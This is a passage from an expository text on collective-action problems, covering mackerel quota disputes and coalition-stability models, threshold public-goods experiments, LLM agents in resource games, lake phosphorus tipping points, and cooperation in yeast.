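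Icelandic boats caught 363 tonnes of mackerel in 2005, 36,706 in 2007 and 112,286 in 2008, when they took 18% of the total catch. These figures come from *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14* (2025), the yearly advice of the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), a scientific body that governments consult on catches. Norway and the EU offered Iceland a quota, but the Icelanders thought it too small for the amount of fish in their waters. The Faroese then compared their own quota with what Iceland was taking and left the agreement in 2009. Their catch rose from 14,062 tonnes that year to 122,050 in 2011.

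In 2010 the EU and Norway signed a ten-year agreement and closed their harbours to Icelandic and Faroese landings (Hougaard, Jensen and Smilgins, 2020, *The Northeast Atlantic Mackerel Crisis*). The Faroese rejoined them in 2014 in return for a larger share, but Iceland stayed out. Since 2010 the parties have not all agreed on a total catch. Each state or group has set its own quota, and catches have averaged 39% above the scientific advice.

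| Year | Iceland's catch | Faroese catch | Total catch | Most that ICES advised | Spawning stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 0.4 | 10 | 550 | 420 | 3,600 |
| 2008 | 112 | 11 | 635 | 456 | 6,700 |
| 2011 | 159 | 122 | 950 | 672 | 10,500 |
| 2014 | 173 | 150 | 1,402 | 1,011 | 12,900 |
| 2018 | 168 | 81 | 1,024 | 551 | 8,700 |
| 2024 | 90 | 72 | 898 | 739 | 3,200 |

All figures are in thousands of tonnes. The spawning stock is the weight of fish old enough to breed, as ICES estimated it in 2025.

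### What a party earns inside and outside an agreement

The 1999 agreement lasted ten years, and the EU and Norway kept cooperating once Iceland and the Faroes were out. Neither would be expected in a plain prisoner's dilemma like the lake, so economists have turned to coalition models, in which some parties can cooperate while others don't.

Toumasatos and Steinshamn describe each party by the share of the stock that it can fish in its own waters over a year. They give the EU, which then included the UK, 50%, Norway 25%, and Iceland and the Faroes 12.5% each. These are rough guesses based on how many months the fish spend in each zone. Each party, or each group that acts as one, then decides how much fish to leave in the sea. A tonne left alive is a sale forgone this year. It becomes more than a tonne next year, but by then the fish have spread out again and the party gets only its own share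 of them. If fishing costs are ignored, it therefore pays to leave more fish only as long as

γ × θ × F′(S) > 1,

where θ is the party's share, γ is the value today of a tonne caught next year, S is the stock left after fishing, and F′(S) is the extra stock next year from leaving one more tonne now. If everyone acts together, θ is 1.

Toumasatos and Steinshamn fitted growth curves to stock and catch data for 1980 to 2015. On one of them, next year's stock is 10,977 × S/(5,965 + S), where S is the stock left after fishing, in thousands of tonnes. With that curve, their discount rate of 5% and no fishing costs, parties acting together would leave 1.93 million tonnes in the sea and catch 754,000 tonnes a year. An extra tonne left in the sea adds at most 1.84 tonnes to next year's stock, so a party with less than 57% of the fish loses by leaving any. Even the EU, with the UK included, has a smaller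 share than that. If all four parties fished independently, each would catch every fish it could, and the stock would be wiped out.

An agreement among the EU, Norway and the Faroes covers 87.5% of the stock, well above 57%. Even if Iceland catches every fish it can reach, the members do best by leaving 1.42 million tonnes uncaught. They then catch 427,000 tonnes a year, and Iceland catches 264,000. In a four-party agreement, Iceland would have received only 94,000 tonnes, an eighth of the total.

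An agreement can hold if the members' joint catch is at least as large as the sum of what each would catch if it alone left and the others stayed together. The joint catch can then be divided in a way that keeps everyone in, and economists call such a coalition potentially internally stable. If the joint catch is smaller than that sum, no division will keep everyone in. The table compares these two quantities in thousands of tonnes a year. In the first row, Iceland's eighth of the fish is divided among the other three parties in proportion to their shares.

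| Agreement | Members' joint catch | What each would catch by leaving | Can it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Norway and Faroes, with no mackerel off Iceland | 754 | EU 0, Norway 333, Faroes 289; total 622 | Yes |
| EU, Norway, Faroes and Iceland | 754 | EU 0, Norway 351, Faroes 264, Iceland 264; total 879 | No |
| EU, Norway and Faroes, with Iceland outside | 427 | EU 0, Norway 122, Faroes 175; total 297 | Yes |

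The original agreement had 132,000 tonnes to spare after giving each member enough to stay. When the fish moved, Iceland became a fourth party that could catch 264,000 tonnes by staying out, but there were no more fish to share. Economists call this the new-member problem. By these calculations, Norway and the EU could not have brought Iceland in without giving another party a reason to leave. If Iceland's share of the stock grows gradually from zero, a four-party agreement becomes impossible at about 5%. Iceland's share of the catch, a rough guide to its share of the stock, was 1% in 2006, 6% in 2007 and 18% in 2008.

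The last row resembles the arrangement of 2014. Without the Faroes, the EU and Norway would catch 178,000 tonnes between them. If they gave the Faroes the 175,000 tonnes it could catch by leaving, they would still have 252,000 for themselves, so they gained by raising the Faroese share. Iceland had no reason to join, because a four-party agreement that gave the other three what they could get by leaving would have left Iceland 139,000 tonnes, about half of what it caught outside.

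These calculations leave out the cost of fishing and the one-off catch from running the stock down. Including the one-off catch does not change any of the results, and fuller models mostly give similar ones. According to Toumasatos and Steinshamn's summary, Ellefsen (2013) found that an agreement among all the players could be stable if there were three, depending on how they divided the gains, but not if there were four.

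### Why the UK's departure from the EU mattered

The EU's entry in the table is always zero because the EU is too large to benefit from the others' restraint by leaving. If it left, no party would hold more than 57% of the stock, all of them would fish without restraint, and the EU would soon have nothing to catch.

In 2017, after the British had voted to leave the EU, Toumasatos and Steinshamn asked what would happen if the UK negotiated for itself. If the EU and the UK each held 25% of the stock, the joint catch under the 2014 arrangement would still be 427,000 tonnes. But any one of the EU, the UK and Norway could now leave and catch 122,000 tonnes, because the remaining members would still hold 62.5% of the stock and continue to conserve it. Together with the Faroes' 175,000 tonnes, the members would want 542,000 tonnes, which is more than the joint catch, so the agreement could no longer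 hold even though the stock was the same.

The full model allows fishing costs to rise as the stock shrinks and uses two alternative growth curves. The 2014 arrangement was stable in all eight scenarios with four players, but in only one case with five. With five players, the result also depended on the growth curve and on how strongly costs respond to the size of the stock.

Hougaard and colleagues got a different answer from a different model, in which a larger total catch lowers the price of mackerel and every coalition short of a full one maximises this year's profit without regard to the stock. The only stable pattern was Iceland and the Faroes together, with the EU and Norway each alone, which has never happened. When the researchers lowered the estimated costs of the coalitions that include Norway, the patterns of 2010 and 2014 became stable. They had no cost figures for the Faroes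 and had to adapt Iceland's. So the models are a poor guide to which partial agreement will form. They are more convincing about the full agreement, because it remained unstable under every change that Hougaard and colleagues made to the growth of the stock or the demand for fish.

### Why the overfishing was milder than predicted

Hannesson's model has five players, the fifth being the fleets in international waters, and tracks the fish quarter by quarter using catch records from 1977 to 2011. If the cost of catching a tonne does not depend on how many fish there are, each player empties its own waters, as in the calculations above. Hannesson thinks this assumption may be close to the truth for mackerel boats, but he also tries a version in which fish cost more to catch when stocks are thinner. He sets the cost so that the level of fishing in 2011 would have been ideal for a united fleet.

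| Who cooperates | Stock left after fishing (million tonnes) | Profits |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 4.2 | |
| Everyone but Iceland | 3.1 | Iceland's more than double, the others' fall by about half |
| Everyone but Iceland and the Faroes | 2.6 | The others lose a further quarter of what they earned under full cooperation |
| Nobody | 2.2 | At most about half of what each earned under full cooperation |

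Without cooperation, profits would be lower and the fish stock smaller. Total catches would be at least as large, but they would take much more fishing effort.

Hannesson's model predicts much larger catches than Iceland and the Faroes actually took. In the model, each of them, acting alone, would have caught about a million tonnes in its first year outside the agreement and some 250,000 a year in the long run. Their actual catches in 2011 were about 160,000 and 120,000 tonnes. Fishing may cost more than Hannesson assumed, but higher costs should also have made the parties fish lightly while they were cooperating, and according to estimates made at the time, they fished harder before 2006 than afterwards. A shortage of boats also seems unlikely to explain the difference, since Iceland and the Faroes were setting limits on their own fleets.

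Hannesson suggests that the parties hold back because they know that unrestrained fishing would ruin them all, and he compares this to mutually assured destruction. The threat resembles the fish farmers' vow to stop filtering for good as soon as one of them did, except that nobody has had to say it aloud. He offers this as a conjecture, having rejected the other explanations he considered for why the outcome differs from the model's prediction.

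The strength of such a threat depends on why the fish moved. Hannesson first supposes that mackerel reach Iceland only when the stock exceeds 3.5 million tonnes. Iceland then gains by leaving an agreement if nobody follows, but if everyone fishes freely, the stock never again grows large enough to reach Iceland, which earns nothing after the first year. He then supposes that the fish spread out at random from year to year. Iceland and the Faroes then do slightly better with no cooperation than with full cooperation, and the EU and Norway have the most to lose. Later catches fit the first assumption badly. ICES estimates that the stock was smaller in 2024 than in 2006, yet Iceland caught 89,614 tonnes in 2024 and 4,222 in 2006. Part of the 2024 catch may have come from international waters, which would weaken the comparison.

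### The agreement and the stock

According to ICES figures, the agreement did not keep catches within the scientific advice even before it broke down. From 2000 to 2008 the three parties set totals that were almost always within the advice or less than 1% above it (2003 was 8% above), but their boats caught more than the totals allowed. From 2000 to 2006, before Iceland caught a significant amount, catches averaged 15% above the advice. Some of the excess was fish that crews threw back dead, and some came from international waters that the totals did not fully cover. In 2005 the gap between official catch reports and ICES's estimate was 66,000 tonnes.

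The stock was also smaller in 2002, at 2.3 million tonnes, than in 2025. By 2014 it had grown more than fivefold because an unusual number of young fish survived. Most of that growth came while the agreement was breaking down. About 19 billion two-year-olds joined the stock each year from 2008 to 2013. For some years there was enough mackerel for every state to exceed the advised catch without visible harm. Then the number of young fish fell, averaging about 5 billion a year from 2017 to 2024, while the states went on catching about a million tonnes a year.

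Biologists measure how heavily a stock is fished by its fishing mortality. A value of 0.2 means that boats remove about 18% of the fish in a year, ignoring other causes of death. ICES estimates that fishing mortality was 0.37 in 2002 and 2003, under the agreement, and 0.11 in 2019, when there was no agreement. In 2022 it passed 0.191, the rate that gives the largest sustainable catch, and in 2024 it reached 0.27. From 2010 to 2024 the states caught 4.1 million tonnes more than the maximum ICES advised. That is more than the whole spawning stock of 2025, though many of those fish would have died of other causes by then.

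Several of these numbers date from 2025, when ICES changed its assumption about how many mackerel die naturally, which raised its estimates of the stock and lowered its estimates of fishing mortality. Using the 2012 assessment, Hannesson put the 2011 stock a little above 4 million tonnes and its fishing mortality at 0.27. ICES now estimates 10.5 million tonnes and 0.155. By the new estimates, fishing pressure stayed below the sustainable rate every year from 2009 to 2021, so the advice the states exceeded now looks too cautious for much of that time. The mild overfishing that puzzled Hannesson therefore looks milder still, and the revision is a reason not to read too much into any single year's figure.

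### An agreement without the EU

In September 2025 ICES estimated the spawning stock at 2.74 million tonnes, below its limit of 3.07 million. The limit is a warning level based on years such as 2002, 2004 and 2005, when fairly small stocks produced plenty of young. Biologists have measured tipping points for some laboratory populations, but not for mackerel. ICES gives much stricter advice when the stock is below the limit. For 2026 it recommended a catch of at most 174,357 tonnes, 70% less than it had advised for 2025, and published the risks of other catch levels.

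| Catch in 2026 (tonnes) | Chance that the stock is below the limit in 2027 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 39% |
| 174,357 | 50% |
| 299,010 | 57% |
| 435,390 | 65% |
| 755,143, the same as in 2025 | 79% |

On 15 December 2025 the Faroes, Iceland, Norway and the UK agreed on a total mackerel catch of 299,010 tonnes. They set it using a rule that reduces fishing mortality in proportion to the shortfall in the stock, and they have asked ICES to test the same rule for long-term use. Their shares, listed in the UK government's *Agreed Record of Fisheries Consultations* (2025), add up to 79.45%. The terms run to the end of 2028, after which a party must give at least 12 months' notice before leaving. Iceland had finally joined a quota agreement with its neighbours, but the EU was not a party to it. The EU's customary share is 21.85%, according to PelAC (2026), a council that advises the EU on these fisheries.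 Adding that share would bring the total to 101.3%, before counting any catch by Greenland or Russia.

Under the simple calculation, such an agreement could hold. With the EU's quarter of the stock outside, the four members would catch 178,000 tonnes a year. If Norway or the UK left, the others would hold only half of the stock, too little to be worth conserving, so the agreement would collapse and neither country would gain by leaving. Iceland and the Faroes could each catch 61,000 tonnes by leaving, but the joint catch is large enough to give them both that much.

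In the same calculation, the EU fishes its waters bare and catches 351,000 tonnes, twice as much as the four parties together. In reality, the EU has been far more restrained. Its ministers adopted the four parties' total and calculated the EU's quotas from it, to keep what the European Commission (2026) called a "level playing field". According to the four parties, as reported by World Fishing, their deal would hold the coastal states to about 107.5% of the total, compared with almost 118% before. This may be an example of Hannesson's tacit cooperation, since the parties can't agree on shares but accept a common total and together exceed it only slightly. Negotiations over the shares made no progress in January 2026, and the European Commission's *Commission regrets lack of progress in coastal states consultations on mackerel* (2026) reported none in March.

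Russia set itself a quota of 67,548 tonnes for 2026, more than a fifth of the four-party total. The members of the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission, which regulates fishing in the region's international waters, responded by capping Russian catches there at 1,495 tonnes. From 28 August 2026 their vessels may not refuel Russian boats that have exceeded the cap, or take mackerel from them at sea, as The Brussels Times reported in *EU-led restrictions slash Russian mackerel catch limits in tough new crackdown* (2026). The EU, the UK and Iceland also bar such boats from their ports. These measures are the closest the mackerel states have come to a fine since the landing bans of 2010, which did not bring Iceland back. The cost to Russia depends on how well its fleet can manage without other countries' harbours and tankers.

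*Kvoteråd for pelagiske arter 2027* (Norwegian Institute of Marine Research, 30 September 2026) reported a spawning stock of 3.2 million tonnes, just above the limit. It expected the year's catch to be about 400,000 tonnes, roughly half the 2025 catch but still more than twice what ICES had advised. For 2027 ICES recommends at most 352,938 tonnes. Even if the states comply, the stock has a 33% chance of being below the limit again in 2028.

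A representative of the Scottish mackerel industry said the improvement vindicated the states that had set the 2026 total (Strong, *Industry welcomes mackerel stock increase*, 2026). The smaller catch helped, but a year earlier ICES had expected a stock of about 2.7 million tonnes for 2026 whether the states caught 299,010 tonnes or none. The Norwegian institute credits the improvement partly to a good number of two-year-old fish, which hatched in 2024, before the four parties reached any agreement.

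The advised catch for 2027 is double that for 2026, but it is still a cut of 11% (NewsIreland.EU, *Scientists advise cutting mackerel catch*, 2026) because the states were catching far more than the earlier advice allowed. To follow the new advice, they would have to reduce their catches again just as the stock is improving. At the start of October, the coastal states still had no agreement that included all of them, and European supermarkets were pressing the industry for a lasting solution (Sturgeon, *Retailers Warn Europe's Fishing Industry to Stop Overfishing*, 2026).

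## Experiments on avoiding a shared catastrophe

The states that fish mackerel have a warning level for their stock, but nobody has measured how small the stock could get before it stopped recovering. It is hard to tell from one fishery how much this gap in knowledge matters, because the fish, the weather and the politics all change at once, so economists and biologists have recreated the problem in the laboratory. A group of players must together contribute enough to avoid crossing a dangerous threshold. If the total falls short, every player loses a large sum, including those who contributed.

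### What a known line changes

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) had groups of ten students buy poker chips. The chips stood for cuts in emissions, but the students did not know this. Each student could buy up to ten chips at 10 cents each and up to ten others at 1 euro each. Every chip bought paid 5 cents to each of the ten players.

Without a danger line this is a prisoner's dilemma. A cheap chip costs its buyer 10 cents and returns 5, so each player earns more by not buying it, although the group as a whole gets back 50 cents. An expensive chip is a bad buy even for the group. Barrett and Dannenberg then added a line. Unless the group bought at least 150 chips, every player lost 15 euros. The table shows what a player with the starting 11 euros ends up with when all ten do the same. (A separate 20 euros covered any losses.)

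| Chips each player buys | Result without a line (euros) | Result with a line at 150 chips (euros) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.00 | −4.00 |
| 10 | 15.00 | 0.00 |
| 15 | 12.50 | 12.50 |
| 20 | 10.00 | 10.00 |

Suppose nine players buy 15 chips each. The tenth would save 5.25 euros by buying none but lose 15, so he does better to buy 15 too, and avoiding the catastrophe this way is a Nash equilibrium. Everyone buying nothing is also an equilibrium, because one player can buy at most 20 chips and cannot reach 150 alone. The 150-chip threshold turns the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. A player who expects the other nine to buy at least 130 chips gains by filling any remaining gap, since even 20 chips cost only 10 euros after the 5-cent returns, but if he expects them to buy fewer, he does best to buy none.

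Before buying, the players proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding. Eight of the ten groups reached 150 chips. A group that aims for exactly 150 has no margin if one player falls short. In each of the other two groups, a single player bought far fewer chips than pledged, and all ten players lost their 15 euros.

The loss also has to be likely enough. In 2008, the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues ran the experiment that started this line of research. Six players had 40 euros each and gave 0, 2 or 4 euros in each of ten rounds. If the group collected 120 euros, the money paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change and the players kept the rest. If not, they lost whatever they had left with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the version. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, a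 later study that repeated the 90% version, reports that most groups in the 2008 experiment missed the target and that only about half reached it even at 90%.

A player who gives a fair share of 20 euros keeps the other 20 if the group reaches its target. If he gives nothing and the group fails, he keeps 40 with probability 1 − p, where p is the risk of loss. Giving pays only if 20 is at least 40(1 − p), which means p must be at least one half. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) prove in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* that unequal shares don't change this threshold, so no equilibrium reaches the target below it. Milinski's three versions have risks above, at and below the threshold. At 10%, players would have kept 36 euros on average by giving nothing, compared with 20 by giving a fair share. At 90%, narrowly missing the target was the worst result. Members of a group that collected 118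 euros were left with about 2 euros each on average, compared with 4 if the group collected nothing.

### A line that could be anywhere in a range

Now suppose that the players don't know where the line is, only that it is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range of width w. Crossing it costs each player X, and the last unit of contribution costs c. If the group is contributing up to the safe end of the range, a player who gives one unit less saves c and raises the chance of catastrophe by 1/w, an expected loss of X/w. Contributing up to the safe end is therefore an equilibrium only if

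X/w ≥ c, or w ≤ X/c.

The comparison is the same for every unit in the range, so if the last unit isn't worth paying for, neither is the one before it, and contributions fall to zero.

With X = 15 and c = 1, the critical width is 15. If the range is 14 units wide, a player who gives one unit less saves 1 euro but loses 1.07 on average. If it is 16 units wide, he loses only 0.94, so he gives less. In the chip game each buyer gets 5 cents back per chip, which lowers c to 0.95 and raises the critical width to 15.8, still between 14 and 16. If the line is between 143 and 157, players who buy up to the safe end finish with about 12.15 euros each. If it is between 142 and 158, buying up to the safe end would still leave them with 12.10 each, but the only equilibrium is to buy nothing and finish with −4. Widening the range by two chips therefore costs each player about 16 euros. A group that could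 bind its members would buy all 158 chips, because each extra chip protects ten people, but an individual buyer counts only his own protection.

In their 2012 experiment, Barrett and Dannenberg compared the known line at 150 chips with one that could lie anywhere from 100 to 200, a range far wider than the critical value. With the uncertain line, nine of the ten groups bought too few chips to have any chance of avoiding the loss, and the tenth had a 7% chance. The researchers also tested a known line with an unknown loss of 10 to 20 euros, and all ten groups avoided the loss. This fits the condition, in which only the average of the loss X matters. When both the line and the loss were uncertain, seven groups had no chance of avoiding the loss, and the best of the other three had a 20% chance.

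In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested three narrower ranges to see whether behaviour changes near the critical width, and compared them with the two from 2012. Each row of the table covers ten groups of ten players. In every row, a player who buys one fewer expensive chip saves 0.95 euros.

| Where the line can lie | Expected loss from one chip fewer (euros) | Average chips bought by a group | Groups certain to be safe | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
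|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 exactly | 15.00 | 150.9 | 8 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 1.50 | 153.5 | 4 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0.75 | 117.4 | 0 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0.50 | 112.9 | 0 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0.15 | 77.2 | 0 | 18% |

The six groups in the second row that were not certain to be safe still had a 30% to 80% chance of being safe. In the third row, the best group bought 139 chips, one too few to have any chance of being safe. The average proposal rose from 152 chips in the first row to 166 in the last, so the players with the least reason to contribute proposed the highest targets.

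The break falls between widths of 10 and 20, as the theory predicts, though the experiment cannot locate it more precisely. Once the good equilibrium has gone, the theory predicts that nobody buys a chip, yet even with the widest range the groups bought 77. Many players bought exactly the ten cheap chips, which cost them only 50 cents after their own return. This generosity softened the fall in contributions but did not prevent the catastrophe.

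### Later experiments, and how far they carry

The players in these experiments were students at the University of Magdeburg, and the catastrophe could cost them at most 20 euros. Barrett and Dannenberg list twelve earlier experiments with uncertain thresholds, all but one of which also used students. In the theory, small stakes make no difference, because the critical width depends only on the ratio of X to c. In practice, people can be generous with small sums, while a government that has to close power stations may not be. Countries also differ in size and wealth, and they don't know the two ends of the range. If the threshold were more likely to be near the middle of the range than near the ends, each of the last few units would reduce the risk by less than 1/w, and players would stop short of the safe end even when the range was fairly narrow.

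Uncertainty about the threshold also reduced contributions in an experiment in another country with a different design. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested 240 people from the University of Western Australia in a ten-round game like Milinski's, in which a group that fell short of the threshold lost 90% of what its members had left. Some groups knew that the threshold was 120 dollars, while others knew only that it was between 0 and 240. The groups that knew the threshold contributed 119 dollars on average, and the others contributed 101.40. An earlier experiment with the same two versions produced averages of 121.20 and 101.40 euros.

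Hurlstone and colleagues also tested whether better science could help a group that had started out uncertain. In two further versions, the players began with the full range and learned unexpectedly in round 6 that it had narrowed.

| What the players knew | Average group contribution (dollars) | Predicted equilibrium (dollars) | Groups that reached 120 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line at 120 | 119.0 | 120.0 | 90% |
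| 0 to 240 throughout | 101.4 | 11.4 | 30% |
| 84 to 156 from round 6 | 109.4 | 99.4 | 40% |
| 108 to 132 from round 6 | 124.2 | 124.7 | 70% |

The narrower warning seems to have worked, since contributions jumped in round 6. But with ten groups per version, the difference between 70% and 30% could be chance. Only two of those ten groups reached 132 dollars, the amount that guaranteed safety, although that would have cost each member just 22 dollars.

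The predicted equilibria in the table decline gradually as the range widens, whereas in the chip game they drop from the safe end straight to zero. This is because players in the chip game lose a fixed 15 euros, so every chip inside the range is worth the same and they buy either all of them or none. Hurlstone's players lose a share of what they have kept, so the less they contribute, the more they have at stake, and at some point contributing even less no longer benefits them. The sudden collapse in the 2014 experiment therefore depends partly on the loss being the same size for everyone. Where the loss grows with what people have kept, more uncertainty about the threshold should reduce cooperation gradually.

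Barrett and Dannenberg doubt that science will ever narrow the range of possible climate thresholds enough to secure cooperation. They recommend treaties that include penalties, such as the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which restricts trade with countries that stay out. Like a fine on the fish farms, a trade restriction works without anyone knowing where the threshold is, provided countries lose more by staying out than they gain from free riding.

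### Resources that overuse can destroy

People do not always avoid destroying a shared resource, even when they know the safe limit. In Walker and Gardner (1992), *Probabilistic Destruction of Common-Pool Resources*, players drew income from a shared resource and risked destroying it permanently if their combined use went beyond a safe zone. In one version, the safe zone was a single level of use, and the best equilibrium carried a real risk of destruction. Every group destroyed the resource, most of them fairly quickly. In another version, the safe zone was wider, and one equilibrium was completely safe and earned nearly as much as the group could make. Some groups came close to this equilibrium but did not settle there, and groups in this version generally destroyed the resource too.

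These players could not talk to one another. Muller and Vickers (1996), in *Communication in a Common Pool Resource Environment with Probabilistic Destruction*, repeated the experiment and got the same rapid destruction. They then let five groups discuss the problem face to face. Three kept to the safe equilibrium and two quickly destroyed the resource. Success depended heavily on whether someone in the group took the lead. Five groups is a small sample, but the result helps to explain why Barrett and Dannenberg's players, who could exchange pledges, did so well when they knew where the line was. In the more recent *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, messages about how players felt and what they expected also improved results, even in culturally mixed groups, but had no effect on committed free riders.

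Talk helps players reach a good equilibrium only if one exists. *Dilemmas, coordination and defection* (Maas, Goemans and colleagues, 2017) models a resource with an uncertain tipping point. Both equilibria in the model involve overuse, and one is certain to destroy the resource. In the paper's one-round experiment, uncertainty made destruction more likely, and taxes and fines prevented it.

### Language models as players

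Since 2024 researchers have also put language models into such games, mostly to learn how software agents acting for different people might treat a shared resource. Piatti and colleagues built a simulated fishery in 2024 in which several copies of a model decide each month how much to catch. Most groups failed to preserve the stock, according to *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026). When other researchers reran the fishery for *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), groups of GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3 still had fish after twelve months, but groups of GPT-4o-mini or any of the Llama models ran out, usually within two months. Groups that took more than 70% of the fish in the first month typically ran out of fish, and those that took less than half lasted the year.

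The newest results come from games closer to Milinski's. In October 2026, Huynh and colleagues had five models play a game with the same amounts as Milinski's, but in unnamed units instead of euros, at eleven levels of risk from zero to certainty. Four of the five gave roughly the fair share of 20 units at every level above zero, although they would have earned more by giving nothing when the risk was below one half. Four of the five also gave at zero risk, where giving could not help anyone. Only GPT-5.6 Luna went from giving little at low risk to giving the fair share at high risk. When the researchers asked separately which choice earned more, several models answered correctly at each level of risk but kept giving the same amount.

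This makes groups of identical models look more dependable than human groups, but their habit of giving 20 leaves no margin if one agent gives less. In mixed groups, one agent that stopped contributing in the last round often caused the others to fail. Companies might plausibly run the five tested models in large numbers, but two of the five do not reason before answering, so the strongest models may play differently.

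Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, had three models write strategies under either a selfish or a public-spirited instruction, then simulated 512 users who tended to switch to strategies that had worked for others. In larger groups, the selfish strategies took over and everyone ended up with little. In their version of the danger line, contributing costs 1, and everyone receives 2 if at least half the group contributes. If each of the other players has a 50% chance of contributing, one player's choice decides the outcome 38% of the time in a group of four and 10% of the time in a group of 64.

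A larger population can help cooperation even though larger groups hurt it. In the experiments by Huynh and colleagues, groups always had six members. When the population was also six, everyone was in the same group, where whoever gave less than the others kept more whether or not the group succeeded, and imitation favoured the stingiest model. With a population of 30, the agents were spread over many groups, and those in successful groups earned more than those in groups that lost everything. Imitation then favoured the model that gave exactly the fair share, at moderate and high risk.

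### The lake that turns cloudy

The danger lines so far were numbers that an experimenter had chosen. Shallow lakes have real ones. Farmers around a lake gain from using fertiliser, and some of its phosphorus runs off into the water, where much of it ends up in the mud on the bottom. When the water holds enough phosphorus, the mud starts to release its own. The usual model of this, with P for phosphorus in the water and L for the runoff from all the farms, is

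dP/dt = L − bP + P²/(P² + 1),

where b is the rate at which the lake clears itself and the last term is the release from the mud. That release is tiny in a clean lake, rises steeply and then levels off.

If b = 0.6 and runoff rises slowly, phosphorus rises with it to about 0.41, when L reaches 0.102. Past that point the clean state disappears, and an imperceptible increase in runoff raises phosphorus to about 1.02, two and a half times as high. To restore the clean lake, the farmers have to cut runoff below 0.090, about 12% less than the level that tipped it. If the lake clears itself more slowly, at b = 0.52, they have to cut runoff to 73% below its tipping level. At b = 0.5 or below, the lake stays cloudy even if they stop polluting altogether.

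The lake becomes a game when several farmers share it. Suppose there are two farmers, b is 0.6, and each farmer's payoff is the logarithm of his own runoff minus P². Each picks a steady level of runoff and cares only about where the lake settles. If they planned together, they would keep phosphorus at 0.33. If each looks after himself, one equilibrium is at 0.36, which is almost as good, but another is at 1.51. At 1.51, each farmer's runoff is 0.105. One farmer's runoff is then enough to keep the lake cloudy, so neither can clear it by cutting back alone.

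The number of farmers also has a critical value. With six, a clean lake with phosphorus at 0.39 is still an equilibrium. With seven on the same lake, each farmer's share of the safe runoff is so small that he does better to pollute freely and put up with cloudy water. The clean equilibrium disappears, and phosphorus settles at 2.6, nearly seven times as high.

Real farmers could also watch the water and adjust their runoff. In *Solving Nash Equilibria in Nonlinear Differential Games for Common-Pool Resources*, Cai, Xepapadeas and de Zeeuw (2026) compute equilibria in which each user's runoff depends on the current state of the lake, including the slow build-up of phosphorus in the mud. They find that such an equilibrium can be close to what the users would choose together, as in the two-farmer case. Whether the users reach it may depend on the lake's starting condition, because if the lake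 is already cloudy, neither of the two farmers has a reason to clean it up alone.

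## Yeast populations that live on a shared food source

Biologists have measured the tipping point for baker's yeast by starting many populations at different densities and seeing which ones died out. The tipping point of a cloudy lake comes from a model, and nobody knows where the mackerel stock would tip.

Yeast grows best on glucose and fructose. It can also live on sucrose (table sugar) if it makes invertase, an enzyme that splits sucrose into these two sugars. The enzyme works just outside the cell's membrane, so the cell captures only about 1% of the sugar it frees, and the rest drifts away to its neighbours. Making the enzyme also slows the cell's growth a little. Cells without SUC2, the gene for invertase, avoid this slowdown and live on sugar that others have freed. Biologists call them cheaters, though "non-producers" is more neutral.

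### Why producers and non-producers coexist

In *Snowdrift game dynamics and facultative cheating in yeast*, Gore, Youk and van Oudenaarden (2009) grew producers and non-producers together. According to *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies* (2013), a commentary on this line of research, most of their mixtures settled into a state where both types survived. On the fish farmers' lake, by contrast, filtering died out because owners without filters always earned more.

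The 1% of its sugar that a producer keeps adds a lot to its growth when sugar is scarce and very little when it is plentiful. Suppose a cell's growth is the square root of the sugar it gets, minus 0.2 if it makes the enzyme, and a producer keeps 1 unit of its own sugar. If the neighbours release nothing, a producer grows at 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 and a non-producer doesn't grow at all. If the neighbours release 99 units, the extra unit adds only 0.05 to the producer's growth, which is less than the 0.2 it loses by making the enzyme. The two types grow equally fast when the neighbours release 5.8 units. If the sugar released is 99 times the share of producers, the population settles at about 6% producers. If growth were proportional to sugar, the extra unit would always add the same amount, and one type would outgrow the other at every mixture.

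The same pattern appears in the T game if we change two payoffs so that a defector who meets a cooperator earns 5, and a cooperator who meets a defector earns 2 instead of 0. With a share x of cooperators, cooperators earn 2 + 2x and defectors earn 1 + 4x, so cooperators do better when x is below one half and defectors do better when it is above. Game theorists call this a snowdrift game, after two drivers stuck behind a drift, each of whom would rather let the other shovel but would shovel alone if the other refused. The middle rest point, which was a tipping point in the original T game, is now the stable equilibrium, while populations of all cooperators or all defectors are unstable.

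### The density at which a population dies out

Many animals do worse when there are few of them, because they have trouble finding mates, hunting in groups or avoiding predators. Ecologists call this the Allee effect. Under a strong Allee effect, a population below a certain density dies out. In *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point*, Dai, Vorselen and colleagues (2012) cite the collapse of the Canadian cod fishery in the 1990s as a likely example of crossing such a threshold.

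Yeast on sucrose has an Allee effect because sparse cells lose nearly all the sugar they free. Each cell grows about 40% faster at an intermediate density than at a low one. But sparse yeast still grows, so Dai and colleagues added a death rate by moving a small fraction of each culture into fresh sucrose solution every day and discarding the rest. At a dilution factor of 750, they kept one part in 750, so the population had to double about 9.6 times a day to hold its size.

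The researchers started cultures of only producers at a wide range of densities and measured the density daily for about a week. They then plotted the ratio of each day's density to the previous day's against the previous day's density. A ratio of 1 means the population exactly replaces itself, and the plotted ratios crossed 1 at two densities. The lower crossing is the tipping point. Populations below it shrank every day, and those above it grew until they reached the upper crossing. When identical cultures started close to the tipping point, some survived and others died.

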